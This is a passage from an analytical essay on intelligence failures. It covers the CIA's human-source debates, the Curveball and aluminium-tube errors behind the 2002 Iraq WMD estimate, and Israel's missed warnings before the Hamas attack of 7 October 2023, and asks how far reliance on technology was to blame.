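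Lasting damage from the 1990s is a weak explanation for this. An officer hired in 2002 would have had more than twenty years' experience by then, and Ratcliffe himself said that remarkably few people leave the CIA. There could still have been a shortage of the most senior officers, who would have joined in the early 1990s. Cotton complained that managers with no field experience had taken over operational jobs, but he blamed a reorganisation under an earlier director, John Brennan.

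Ratcliffe himself pointed to more recent causes. One was "ubiquitous technical surveillance", the cameras, phone records and other digital traces that make it hard for a case officer to meet anyone in secret. If he is right, technology has made human intelligence harder largely because the other side uses it, which is not the reason critics usually give. He also blamed a lack of priority, focus and execution, and thought the CIA tolerated complacency in some cases.

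The complaint is also old. Jeremiah made it in 1998 and Tenet in 2004. In *The Consequences of Eroding Human Intelligence Collection* (The Cipher Brief, 2016), a CIA veteran of 31 years wrote that the human intelligence services were losing their core mission and values. People tend to say such things after a surprise or when a new director is about to take over, and a nominee has an interest in describing a low starting point. Some of Cotton's evidence was also weak. He cited the attack in New Orleans two weeks earlier, but the attacker was an American acting alone in his own country, and a CIA case officer would have had little chance of finding him.

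Ratcliffe may still have been right. The public has no count of the CIA's sources or of how often they answer the questions that matter most, so outsiders can't compare 2025 with 2009 or 1990. The hearing shows at most that more than twenty years of higher spending had not satisfied the people in charge.

The agencies have since gone through another round of cuts. *Le renseignement demande à ses futurs employés des gages de loyauté* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reports that American intelligence froze hiring and reduced its staff for about a year before recruitment picked up again, and that recruiters were paying close attention to applicants' political alignment. Critics quoted in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) say the president is dismantling much of what the agencies built after 2001. *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au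 détriment de l'analyse* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reported in November that Ratcliffe has been strengthening the CIA's operations at the expense of analysis. That may bring in more secrets, but in 2001 the CIA had more than 70 sources and sub-sources reporting on terrorism and only five analysts in its Counterterrorist Center working full-time on what al-Qaeda was planning.

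## Iraq's supposed weapons in 2002: errors from human and technical sources alike

After September 11, critics of the agencies mostly wanted more human sources. In October 2002, American intelligence judged that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. All three judgments were wrong. The biological judgment rested mainly on one human source, the chemical judgment on satellite photographs and the nuclear judgment on a consignment of metal tubes, so the case is a good test of whether human sources would have served the agencies better than technical collection. Unlike the earlier cases, in which the agencies missed an event, this one involved a warning about weapons that did not exist, given five months before the United States led an invasion to remove them.

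### What the estimate claimed and what searchers found

President George W. Bush appointed a commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) to explain the mistake. Its *Case Study*, published in March 2005, compares the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion.

| Subject | The estimate | The Iraq Survey Group |
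|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was restarting its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | No attempt to restart after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | Stocks probably destroyed in 1991 and 1992, no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Production had resumed, with a stockpile of 100 to 500 metric tons | Undeclared stockpile destroyed in 1991, no credible sign of new production |
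| Small drones | Probably for spreading biological agents | For reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some could fly further than the United Nations allowed | Correct |

The agencies had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Americans discovered that its nuclear programme had been far more advanced than any intelligence agency had thought. UN inspectors left in 1998 without accounting for all the old stocks. Even so, the agencies stayed cautious for several years. In December 2000 they saw no major steps towards restarting the nuclear programme, and in 2001 they still had no evidence of large-scale chemical production. The 2002 estimate was much more definite, mostly because of the source, the photographs and the tubes.

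### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. He said that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons to evade inspectors, that one had begun production as early as 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, German intelligence had charge of him. It questioned him and passed the results to the human intelligence branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, that branch sent other American agencies almost 100 reports based on his claims.

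The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. One American met him in May 2000 to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

The DIA did not validate Curveball as a source. Its officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that judging the source was the analysts' job. CIA analysts did check his story and found it detailed, consistent and technically possible, but a trained engineer can invent a technically possible factory. Somebody had to investigate Curveball himself, as well as his reports, to find out whether he had really worked in one.

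Several people had doubts about him before the war.

| Date | Doubt | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route that his trailers supposedly used | Analysts set the images aside and suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall as a deception |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | CIA analysts kept their confidence in him, and that service still officially backed him |
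| Autumn 2002 | A German official told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator | The division chief says he told his superiors, his staff and the analysts |
| 27 January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify the reports | The CIA went on clearing them for public use |
| 4 February 2003 | The division chief says he warned Tenet by telephone | Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball |

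The best chance to settle the matter was a meeting at the CIA on 19 December 2002. An officer from the division that dealt with the Germans argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball, that his story had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. The CIA's analyst for Iraqi biological weapons replied that Curveball's reports were accurate and that another source had confirmed them. The official who had called the meeting regarded the analyst as the expert and played down the doubts in his written summary.

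The doubters did not press harder, partly because they did not know how much depended on Curveball. The division chief at first thought Curveball's information was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The analysts knew how much they relied on Curveball, but they already believed him.

Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, does not remember hearing that Curveball might be a fabricator. The WMD Commission was confident that some version of the doubts had reached him, but found that the criticism grew milder as it moved up the CIA. It found no evidence that anyone told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, about the doubts. Powell spent several days removing questionable material from his speech to the UN Security Council, but Curveball's claims were still in it when he gave it on 5 February 2003.

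German officials later blamed the Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reports that five of them said they had warned that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. Their account is hard to reconcile with his story about the accident, and the Germans had their own reputation to protect. They could also have prevented much of the confusion by letting the CIA talk to him.

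After the invasion, CIA analysts in Iraq found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the mobile programme began there. Travel records confirmed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The Germans finally let the CIA question him in March 2004, and the debriefings lasted three days, according to a document released by the National Archives. He could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that two CIA analysts had meanwhile lost their posts for "causing waves" about him.

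The satellite imagery of the wall was accurate, but the analysts believed the human source instead. Israel's leaders had made the reverse mistake in 1973. Both groups rejected evidence that contradicted their expectations.

### Would more human sources have helped?

In 2001 the CIA had only a handful of Iraqi sources in total, and after 1998 it had none of its own dedicated to reporting on the weapons programmes. The WMD Commission's *Collection*, a chapter on how the agencies gather information, describes a nearly complete failure across every method, human and technical.

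But more sources would not necessarily have corrected the estimate. Three other people, with one report each, appeared to confirm Curveball's account of mobile factories. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and both the estimate and Powell's speech used it. Another took back his story after the invasion.

Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons left. One said Iraq would not admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Officers tended to treat these reports as disinformation. Hiring more case officers would probably have produced more reports, both accurate and false, and the agencies were inclined to believe the false ones.

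Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons and stop work. The WMD Commission thought that doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of them. It also found that the CIA and DIA rewarded case officers mainly for the number of sources they recruited, which encouraged them to choose people who were easy to recruit and knew little. Ordering agencies to find more spies without improving how they validate sources could make that problem worse.

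### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. They obtained samples from a seized shipment, which gave them an unusual amount of physical evidence. They had to determine whether the tubes were for rockets or for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium used in bombs.

The CIA thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges. Analysts at the Department of Energy, the government's main experts on nuclear technology, thought they were for rockets. Oak Ridge, one of the department's laboratories, found that centrifuges made from tubes of this size could work, but that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country trying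 to acquire nuclear weapons had ever run.

The CIA grew more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because rocket specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center called them a very unlikely choice for rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The specialists did not know that rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them within the government in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

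Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and some analysts took this as evidence of a cover story. But Iraq would have said the same thing whether it was telling the truth or hiding a centrifuge programme, so its statement should hardly have changed anyone's opinion. Analysts could settle the question only by comparing the tubes with actual rockets and centrifuges.

The estimate then obscured the disagreement. Without the tubes, the CIA and DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other purchases and from reports, based on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The estimate counted both positions as support for the majority view, though each side rejected the other's main reason.

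More satellites or spies would not have helped much here. The Army's specialists were used to working almost entirely on Soviet weapons and did not look up the Iraqi ones. The loss of experienced staff in the 1990s may have contributed, but the WMD Commission blames a lack of diligence, and checking the rocket would have taken very little work.

### More photographs, more trucks

The judgment that Iraq was making chemical weapons again came mainly from photographs of trucks. From March 2002, image analysts saw distinctive tanker trucks moving to and from ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of this type with chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts concluded that it was moving chemical munitions. They saw so many trucks that they thought Iraq must already have issued the weapons to its forces. They inferred from this that Iraq had resumed production within the past year.

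The WMD Commission calls this "layering", because analysts built each judgment on the previous one without carrying its uncertainty forward. Suppose they had thought each of the three steps 80 percent likely if the earlier ones were true. The chance that all three were true would then have been

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

That is only slightly better than chance, yet the estimate said without qualification that Iraq had resumed production. After the war, image analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, using interviews with its former commanders. They concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

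Truck movements may also not have increased at all. Until 2000, American satellites had photographed Iraq mainly to support air patrols. Photography of suspected weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. In March 2002 it expanded again to include ammunition depots that satellites had not regularly covered. Analysts began to notice more trucks that month, and some did not know that photography had expanded.

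An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead them. Suppose Iraq's behaviour never changes, and tankers appear in 5 percent of photographs of suspected weapons sites and 30 percent of photographs of ammunition depots, perhaps because they deliver water to the depots for fighting fires.

| Places photographed | Photographs a month | Chance of seeing a tanker | Expected sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
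| Suspected sites, before the change | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Suspected sites, after the change | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Newly covered depots, after the change | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| All places, after the change | 100 | 15% | 15 |

Tanker sightings rise from 2 to 15 a month although nothing has happened in Iraq. Dividing by the number of photographs does not remove the increase, because the new photographs come from busier places and the share that shows a tanker still rises from 5 to 15 percent. An analyst has to compare the same sites before and after the change in coverage. At the suspected sites the rate is 5 percent both times, and for the depots there is no earlier rate to compare.

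The WMD Commission wrote only that it "cannot rule out" this possibility, and its public report gives no site-by-site counts that would let outsiders check. But the dates fit well, and satellites had not previously made regular passes over Al Musayyib, one of the sites that most influenced the analysts.

American analysts probably misread a rise in sightings because they did not know how much more the satellites were photographing. A monthly count of photographs of each site would have shown them the increase. Israeli leaders had made a similar mistake when they misread silence because they did not know the listening devices were off.

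A human source known as Curveball lied about mobile biological weapons factories, and this made the errors about chemical weapons worse. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until the reports of the factories pushed them the other way. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too, which made them readier to see chemical weapons in ambiguous photographs.

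### How Britain checked its spies

Britain made a similar mistake with different sources. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review after its chairman, Lord Butler, examined the work of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which runs Britain's human sources abroad. According to a government statement in Hansard (2004), the parliamentary record, the review concluded that post-war checks had thrown doubt on a high proportion of the sources and their reports. The doubtful reports included the well-known claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes.

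Davies (2005) is less critical of the sources in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*. Two of the four main sources supplied about two thirds of the reports that SIS circulated on Iraq. One had first-hand knowledge of some subjects but was repeating what others told him about chemical and biological weapons. The other was passing on claims from a contact who turned out to be unreliable. Reports from the remaining two held up well after the war, and they had given a less worrying picture of Iraq's weapons. Britain could have come closer to the truth by giving these two sources more weight.

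SIS's Requirements sections were supposed to catch such problems. They passed questions to case officers, checked the answers and sent reports to the rest of the government. They needed to be independent of case officers, because an officer who has spent years with an agent may grow too loyal to judge him impartially.

The sections lost that independence over about twenty years. In 1979 SIS merged their directorate with the one that ran operations. After the Cold War it cut its staff by a quarter and its senior staff by 40 percent, and put the sections directly under the managers whose agents they were checking. This seemed harmless partly because the sections' most visible job had been getting reports to the right people, and computers made that easier. Davies admits that observers, including himself, completely overlooked what the change would do to quality control.

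This is the clearest sign in the Iraq case that technology weakened human judgment, but it explains only part of the British failure. SIS warned readers that the unreliable contact had links to opposition groups, but the officials who wrote the assessments still gave his reports too much weight. The Butler Review also looked at Iran, Libya, North Korea and the network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. Davies counts these cases as successes, although SIS had the same weakened checks. It may have had better sources there, or less need to depend on any one of them.

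### Poor methods or a reasonable mistake?

The WMD Commission mostly blamed poor tradecraft, meaning the working methods of collectors and analysts. It accepted that suspecting Iraq was reasonable, but objected that the suspicion had hardened until analysts required proof that Iraq did not have weapons. In one memorandum, the CIA wrote of the mobile factories that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden" (UNSCOM was the UN inspection body). An analyst who reasons this way becomes more confident whether or not inspectors find anything.

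Jervis (2010), in *The Iraq WMD Intelligence Failure*, thinks instead that the inference about Iraq was reasonable on the evidence, though the agencies held it with far too much certainty. He had reviewed the CIA's failure over Iran thirty years earlier. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his book, reports that he did not see Curveball, the tubes and other correctable errors as the root of the problem. He writes that a sound process can also lead to a wrong answer, although people like to believe that "bad outcomes are explained by bad processes".

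The two accounts are closer than they first appear. The Commission doubted that studying Saddam's political position more carefully would have changed the conclusion. Saddam destroyed his weapons to get UN sanctions lifted, but he kept obstructing the inspectors so that his enemies would think he was strong. Even some of his generals believed he had a plan to use chemical weapons.

If better methods had led analysts to set aside Curveball, the tubes and the trucks, they would probably have been left with roughly what they knew in 2000. The agencies said then that Iraq might have weapons and could restart production, but that they had no firm evidence it was doing so. That estimate would still have overstated the danger, but it would have made a much weaker argument for war. Jervis seems right that the level of confidence mattered most, and the Commission seems right that careful checking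 would have lowered it.

Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Commission found no evidence that pressure had changed any judgment, but it relied heavily on the analysts' own accounts. Some analysts acknowledged that the approaching war had led them to assume the worst, because American troops might soon face these weapons. An analyst from the Department of Energy denied any pressure but conceded that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

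### The standards adopted afterwards

Some fixes were simple. The DIA began attaching fabrication notices to the original reports, so that analysts no longer had to remember which sources had lied. In September 2004, the CIA began describing its sources more fully. For national estimates, the agency that supplied a source now had to confirm that the source was reliable.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 later set nine broader standards for written analysis. They require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain how uncertain they are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. An estimate that met them would have told readers that the evidence for the mobile factories came almost entirely from one man whom the CIA had never questioned. The standards would have helped less with the trucks, because analysts could not describe a change in photography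 they did not know about.

Cooper, who had worked for the WMD Commission, doubted in 2005 that reorganising the agencies would fix failures rooted in their habits. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls the adoption of common standards a high point, but warns that following them may become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". It complains that the rules on formatting endnotes are almost as detailed as a publisher's style manual, while usefulness to the reader comes fifth among the nine standards.

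The article doesn't count how often analysts follow procedures without thinking, so the warning is one writer's opinion. But the danger is real, because the WMD Commission found that using the CIA's formal prewar system for validating sources could become an exercise in "checking the boxes".

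## Israel's signals intelligence unit and the Hamas attack of October 2023

After the Yom Kippur attack of 1973, Israel tried to make sure that no enemy would surprise it again. On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after that attack, about 5,000 attackers broke out of the Gaza Strip into southern Israel, killed more than 1,200 people and took more than 200 hostages. Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, had planned the attack for years.

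Critics soon blamed Israel's faith in technology, with more justification than in most of the earlier cases. But Israel had obtained a detailed copy of the attack plan more than a year before the attack, and one of the few people who took it seriously worked in the technical unit that the critics blame.

### A costly barrier and fewer listeners

Israel's barrier along the Gaza border cost about $1.5 billion. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a concrete wall six metres high, with sensors to detect movement and remote-controlled machine guns meant to reduce the number of soldiers needed there. Even if everything had worked, the sensors would have given only a few minutes' warning. Hamas had studied them, and it destroyed them or cut their power at the start of the attack. According to Zitun's *Military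 intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the IDF's own investigators found that confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops on the border.

Unit 8200, the largest unit in the IDF, intercepts communications for Military Intelligence. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the unit had for years concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and deliberately did not follow junior commanders or ordinary fighters. Hanauer and Connell cite press reports that in 2021 intelligence officials reduced the staff covering Gaza and stopped collecting there at night and at weekends. The unit also stopped intercepting Hamas's hand-held radios because officials thought it was a waste of effort. It is hard to know what the unit would have learned from the radios before the attack, since Hamas reportedly used wired telephones for much of its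 planning.

Following only the leaders became a worse policy as the attack came closer. IDF investigators found that Hamas had at first briefed dozens of operatives, then hundreds by the evening of Friday 6 October, and thousands of people overnight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows the plan has a 1 percent chance of revealing it on a channel that Israel can intercept. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is

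1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of slipping up, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent among 20 leaders and more than 99 percent among 500 fighters. Leaders are probably also more careful than fighters. But a fighter's slip on a Friday night is useful only if somebody is listening to fighters then.

Israel had few human sources in Gaza. The Shin Bet, its domestic security service, was responsible for recruiting them, but it lost easy access when Israel withdrew its settlers in 2005, and Hamas took over two years later. Israel also let few Gazans in to work, which left the Shin Bet with fewer people to approach. Israel Hayom's *Failure in handling intelligence Shin Bet investigation of October 7 massacre released* (2025) reports that the service was still trying to recover from a failed operation in the Gazan city of Khan Younis in 2018. The IDF also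 downgraded the unit that monitored Arabic social media and news, then closed it in December 2021.

The Shin Bet's investigators also found that the agency had no effective warning model, roughly a way of combining signs to decide when they justified an alert. It did have software that could detect when Hamas activated its communications network. Jacob Rimer, a former security official, claims that Unit 8200's alert systems were offline in the hours before the attack and that another important system was off for the Sukkot holiday (Rimer, in *October 7 failure*). He gives no source. If he is right, this would resemble the case of the silent listening devices in 1973, but there is no sign that commanders in 2023 felt safe because these systems were quiet.

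### The plan called Jericho Wall

Israel first obtained a Hamas plan for an invasion in 2018. In May 2022 it got a more detailed version, about 40 pages long, which the IDF called Jericho Wall. The plan called for Hamas to attack on a Jewish holiday or the Sabbath, use drones to knock out cameras and communications equipment, and then overrun military bases and kibbutzim, the communal villages near the border. Hamas followed the plan almost exactly on 7 October 2023, which was both a holiday and a Sabbath.

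Many people in the army knew about the plan. Together, Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* and the other published accounts show roughly how widely it circulated.

| Date | Who dealt with the plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Military Intelligence, the Shin Bet and, according to Ynetnews, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu | Neither service made it a scenario to prepare for |
| May 2022 | The heads of Military Intelligence and Southern Command | Senior officials thought Hamas incapable of it |
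| July 2022 | The intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border | He called it the gravest threat the IDF faced there |
| July 2022 | Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division | He ordered preparations for such a war, but none followed |
| November 2022 | Southern Command | A document of about 60 pages gave one page to a large attack above ground and called it a "raid" |
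| January 2023 | Herzi Halevi, the new chief of staff, on a visit to Southern Command | Nobody mentioned the plan to him |

Halevi first heard of Jericho Wall after the war began, though he had run both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Shlomi Binder, who headed the Operations Division at the time of the attack, had never been briefed on it either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*.

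Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build. That was a fair guess from a single document, but a worse one once Israel had two versions, four years apart, the second much more practical. But some of the officers who reviewed the 2022 version did not know about the earlier one. People familiar with the testimony think Southern Command might have asked for more troops if it had known how long Hamas had been working on the idea.

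According to Zitun, Southern Command was preparing for at most about 70 attackers crossing in two places, roughly a seventieth of the number who came. Another account gives six to eight crossing points but only several dozen attackers.

Hanauer and Connell point out that nobody told analysts to look for signs that Hamas was putting the plan into practice. American analysts had done this kind of work against the Soviet Union and neglected it before September 11. It would have been easier against Hamas, whose own plan listed the preparations. Anyone with the plan could have asked each month whether Hamas had acquired the drones, trained the battalions and learned where the cameras were.

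### Sergeant V and the border observers

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom the Israeli press usually calls V, compared Hamas's attack plan with what the group was doing. In July 2023 she reported that several battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were drilling twice a week to seize kibbutzim. "This is a plan designed to start a war," she wrote. Several colleagues agreed with her. A lieutenant colonel replied that the scenario was "completely imaginary" and that analysts needed to separate what Hamas did for show from what was realistic.

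The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* identifies him as Aryeh Amidror, the division's intelligence officer at the time of the attack. Around the end of September, V wrote to officers in the division again, saying that the plan no longer existed only on paper. Amidror told her that a raid was unlikely and that they would discuss it after Sukkot. Hamas attacked on Simchat Torah, which immediately follows Sukkot.

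The border observers, mostly young women doing their military service, also gathered evidence as they watched the fence through cameras and other sensors. They reported Hamas fighters practising on replicas of a tank, an observation post and kibbutzim, and flying drones along the fence every day. People in civilian clothes came up to the fence with maps and dug holes, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Superiors told one observer that the people at the fence were farmers. A senior commander threatened another with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

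V had stronger evidence of a planned attack than any single drill could provide. The drills matched a plan that Hamas presumably thought was secret, and they were becoming more frequent. Fighters putting on a show for their supporters had no obvious reason to follow a secret plan so closely. The observers were also seeing what she was hearing, so the evidence did not depend on one source. An officer might understandably discount one drill, since training for a real attack and training to impress supporters may look much the same from across a fence. But officers explained away each report by itself, and apparently nobody put them all in one assessment.

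The Shin Bet had one report from a human source in Gaza, who said Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur, at the end of September. The attack came some days later. The source was credible, but managers thought the report unimportant and did not pass it to their superiors. They reasoned that "if this really nears implementation, we'll receive additional intelligence".

Officials set aside a human warning because other systems showed nothing, which is close to the most damaging kind of evidence against relying on technical collection. The managers did not specify what additional intelligence they expected. But with so few human sources in Gaza, most of it would have had to come from technical collection, and Unit 8200 had reduced its coverage of the territory two years earlier. It is unclear whether the managers knew about those cuts. If they did not, they were overestimating how much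 intelligence they would receive.

Ten days before the attack, however, Netanyahu and his defence minister agreed with Halevi and Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, that Hamas did not want an escalation. Egypt's intelligence chief reportedly telephoned Netanyahu at about that time to warn of "a terrible operation", though Netanyahu denied receiving such a warning. The IDF had also set up "red teams" in September to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of the month they largely agreed with the prevailing view, and their further conclusions were due in November. The head of the older unit for contrary opinions, created after the 1973 war, has said that he warned of a coming confrontation in those weeks. Having a procedure for disagreement evidently did not guarantee that anyone would disagree or that leaders would listen.

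### The night of 6 to 7 October

Hamas had organised violent protests at the border through the summer. On Friday 6 October the border was quiet, and some commanders took the chance to go home or brought their children to stay on the base. "The border was so quiet that I had nothing to write," one duty intelligence officer later said of his daily report.

| Time | Who | What they learned or did |
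|---|---|---|
| By 5 October | Shin Bet | About 45 Hamas communication devices had become active |
| 6 October, about 9 p.m. | IDF | Received word of unusual activity on Hamas's network |
| 7 October, about 1 a.m. | Shin Bet's southern region | Reported signs of preparation for an attack, but judged that Hamas did not want a campaign |
| 2:30 a.m. | Binder, Operations Division | First heard of suspicious activity |
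| About 3 a.m. | Finkelman, now head of Southern Command | Reportedly thought Hamas was drilling or feared an Israeli attack |
| 3:03 a.m. | Shin Bet | Warned the army, police and National Security Council of possible "offensive action" |
| 4:30 a.m. | Bar | Met his regional heads, who prepared for a small raid or kidnapping and sent a special team south |
| 6:29 a.m. | Hamas | Attacked |

The devices were mostly mobile phones with Israeli SIM cards, which would work better inside Israel. Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking, 38 of them during the Jewish holidays of 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in 2023, so 45 did not look alarming. But Israel learned after the attack that Hamas had considered attacking on both earlier occasions. The two apparent false alarms may have been real preparations that Hamas called off, as Sadat had done in May 1973.

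Military Intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs that night, including the SIM cards and suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Officers found a reason to discount each of them, usually that they had seen something similar before. An example with invented numbers shows the danger of taking the signs one at a time. Suppose the chance of an attack that night is 1 percent, and each sign is twice as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance only to about 2 percent. If the five signs are independent, the odds after all of them are

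(1 / 99) × 2⁵ = 32 / 99

which is a chance of about 24 percent. The real signs were not independent, because a large drill could have produced several of them together, so the true figure would have been lower. It would probably still have been high enough to wake a battalion commander.

Hardly anyone could have put the signs together, because few people saw them all. Aharon Haliva, the head of Military Intelligence, heard about the activity but did not join the night's main discussion. The air force prepared two surveillance drones and put air defence units on higher alert, but its officers had only part of the information and its commander was not briefed. Investigators concluded that one person with all the information would probably have raised the alarm.

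Commanders also worried that a visible alert would show Hamas what Israel could detect, so they left the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division at their normal readiness. Of those soldiers, 157 died fighting that day. The fear had some basis, since India had learned from American disclosures before 1998 what the United States could detect. But the investigators thought the army could have prepared better without exposing its sources. The Shin Bet sent its warning almost three and a half hours before the attack, and a battalion commander who was among the first to respond said one hour's notice would have been enough for him to get his fighters out and close the roads.

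Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, went further and told fellow officers that Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, would have abandoned the attack if he had seen tanks at the border and drones overhead (Yehoshua, in *October 7 was not an accident*). Sariel's unit was not responsible for moving tanks, so his argument shifts some of the blame away from it, though he also admitted that he had failed and asked for forgiveness. If he is right, a small precaution could have prevented the attack, and the warning would then have looked like another false alarm.

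### What the investigators found

The IDF published its main findings early in 2025. They describe an entrenched belief that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one, and that Israel would learn in time if this changed. Analysts focused on Hamas's intentions and too little on its capabilities. One investigation found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This is hard to reconcile with V's e-mails, unless the finding means only that nobody predicted the day. According to accounts given to a later review of how the army had handled Jericho Wall, two or three junior officers, including V, had insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

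The Shin Bet released its own findings a few days after the IDF. The service said it had failed to treat the plan as a real threat, and it also blamed an unclear division of work with the army and the shortage of human sources. It criticised the government's policy of buying calm, under which Qatari money reached Gaza. The service insisted that it had not underestimated Hamas or believed that Israel had deterred it. Yet in a summary at 1 a.m. on the night of the attack, the service judged that Hamas was not interested in escalation, and Bar had agreed with that view in late September.

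In November 2025 a panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reported on the quality of the army's inquiries. It surveyed 25 of them, according to Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Israel National News lists the panel's six main causes of the disaster: a mistaken picture of Hamas, poor intelligence, neglect of Jericho Wall, a flawed organisational culture, defences that did not match the threat, and bad decisions on the night. The panel did not list reliance on technology, though that could have contributed to several of the six.

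Roni Numa, another retired general, led the review of Jericho Wall. In July 2026, Israel National News reported, he said he had been "very shocked" to find serious people in the units who thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and understood the culture. He did not say how many listeners the software had replaced, or give an example of a conversation that was misunderstood because of it. Rimer makes a similar complaint about automatic translation.

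### How far technology was to blame

The barrier provides the best evidence against technology because commanders trusted it and so kept fewer soldiers near the villages it was supposed to protect. Its failure therefore did more harm than it would have if they had trusted it less. The Shin Bet managers who waited for more intelligence may have similarly trusted collection too much.

The case against Unit 8200 is less straightforward, because its own people produced the clearest warning. An article in Lawfare calls the unit's report on Hamas's raid training a fine example of tactical warning and says the larger gaps probably lie in analysis and organisation. The observers depended on cameras, and a software tool prompted the Shin Bet's warning at 3:03 a.m. In each of these cases, a machine collected the information, somebody understood at least part of it, and a more senior person judged it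 to be of little importance.

Several of the cuts also reduced technical collection, as when Unit 8200 stopped listening to hand-held radios and reduced its weekend coverage. Israel had shifted its attention from Gaza to Iran, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and the West Bank, and the army had shifted with it. By one count, it had 35 battalions in the West Bank and three on the Gaza border on the day of the attack. Netanyahu had ordered a shift of focus away from Gaza three months before the attack. Gaza's low priority explains these changes better than a preference for machines over people does. It explains the reported use of software in place of Arabic speakers less well, although an army giving Gaza little attention may have found such software especially tempting.

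The belief that Hamas would avoid a war was a human judgment, and Hanauer and Connell put most of the blame on the leaders who held it. They think Israel could probably have prevented or contained the attack with the intelligence it already had. But technology made the belief feel safer, because officials expected to hear about it if Hamas changed its mind, and expected the barrier to hold if they didn't. Someone who doubted either assumption would have had more reason to take V seriously.

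Uri Bar-Joseph thinks this failure was worse than the one in 1973. He told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that in 1973 many people inside Military Intelligence warned of danger and its chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. More human sources would have helped the directorate only if it had been willing to believe them, and it did not act on the one source who spoke up.

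### The same agencies against Hezbollah

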